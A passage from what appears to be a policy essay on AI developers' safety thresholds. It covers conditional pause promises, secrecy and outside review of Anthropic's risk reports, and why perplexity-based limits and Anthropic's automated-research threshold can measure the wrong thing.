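Developers can also make conditional promises, in which each agrees to stop only if the others do. These can still lead to an agreement if each developer can verify what the others are doing, but at present they mostly can't. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions for its own delays apply. OpenAI complained in November that it had borne the burden of pausing its training without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

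### Secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep some information secret. A full account of how their safeguards fail could help someone get around those safeguards, and details of training methods could help a competitor copy a model. But if only the developer sees the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it hasn't reached a trigger or has reached one and ignored it.

Under a sensible compromise in Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers would see the risk report almost unredacted and could publish their disagreements and their opinion of the redactions. The policy requires this review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's officers, board or trust decide whether that is the case, although the trust can also request a review at other times. In July 2026 the company narrowed the group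 guaranteed to see the complete report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, which leaves fewer people able to notice if something important is missing.

### Fixing the wrong measure

A binding threshold also has to measure the right thing, and OpenAI's proposal shows how difficult that is. The proposal would base the limits on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better predictions. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

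According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs. One reason is that models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models both give a whole passage a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰. If one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 50, their perplexities are 2 and 4, although they predict the passage equally well. Labs could fix this by measuring per letter, but they would still have to use the same text and keep it out of training. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

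Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model far more dangerous by letting it reason for longer, while its perplexity stayed the same. A limit on perplexity wouldn't prevent this, just as a limit on selenium in a river wouldn't stop a mine from discharging a different poison.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has a similar problem. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the part of the threshold about the pace of progress applies only if overall AI progress speeds up dramatically. If AI tools doubled researchers' progress while the loss of other sources of progress halved it, the overall pace would stay the same and this part of the threshold wouldn't be crossed, even though the researchers would now depend heavily on AI. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue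 rather than accelerate, and acceleration is the danger it wants to catch. That is reasonable, but it means this part of the threshold can miss a large change in AI's share of the work, much as a late baseline at Pinedale hid the earlier loss of deer.

These problems are a good reason to use several measures and keep revising them, but a weaker reason to let developers revise them alone. Developers could be allowed to tighten the limits immediately but need an outside body's approval to loosen them, as with a mine's triggers.
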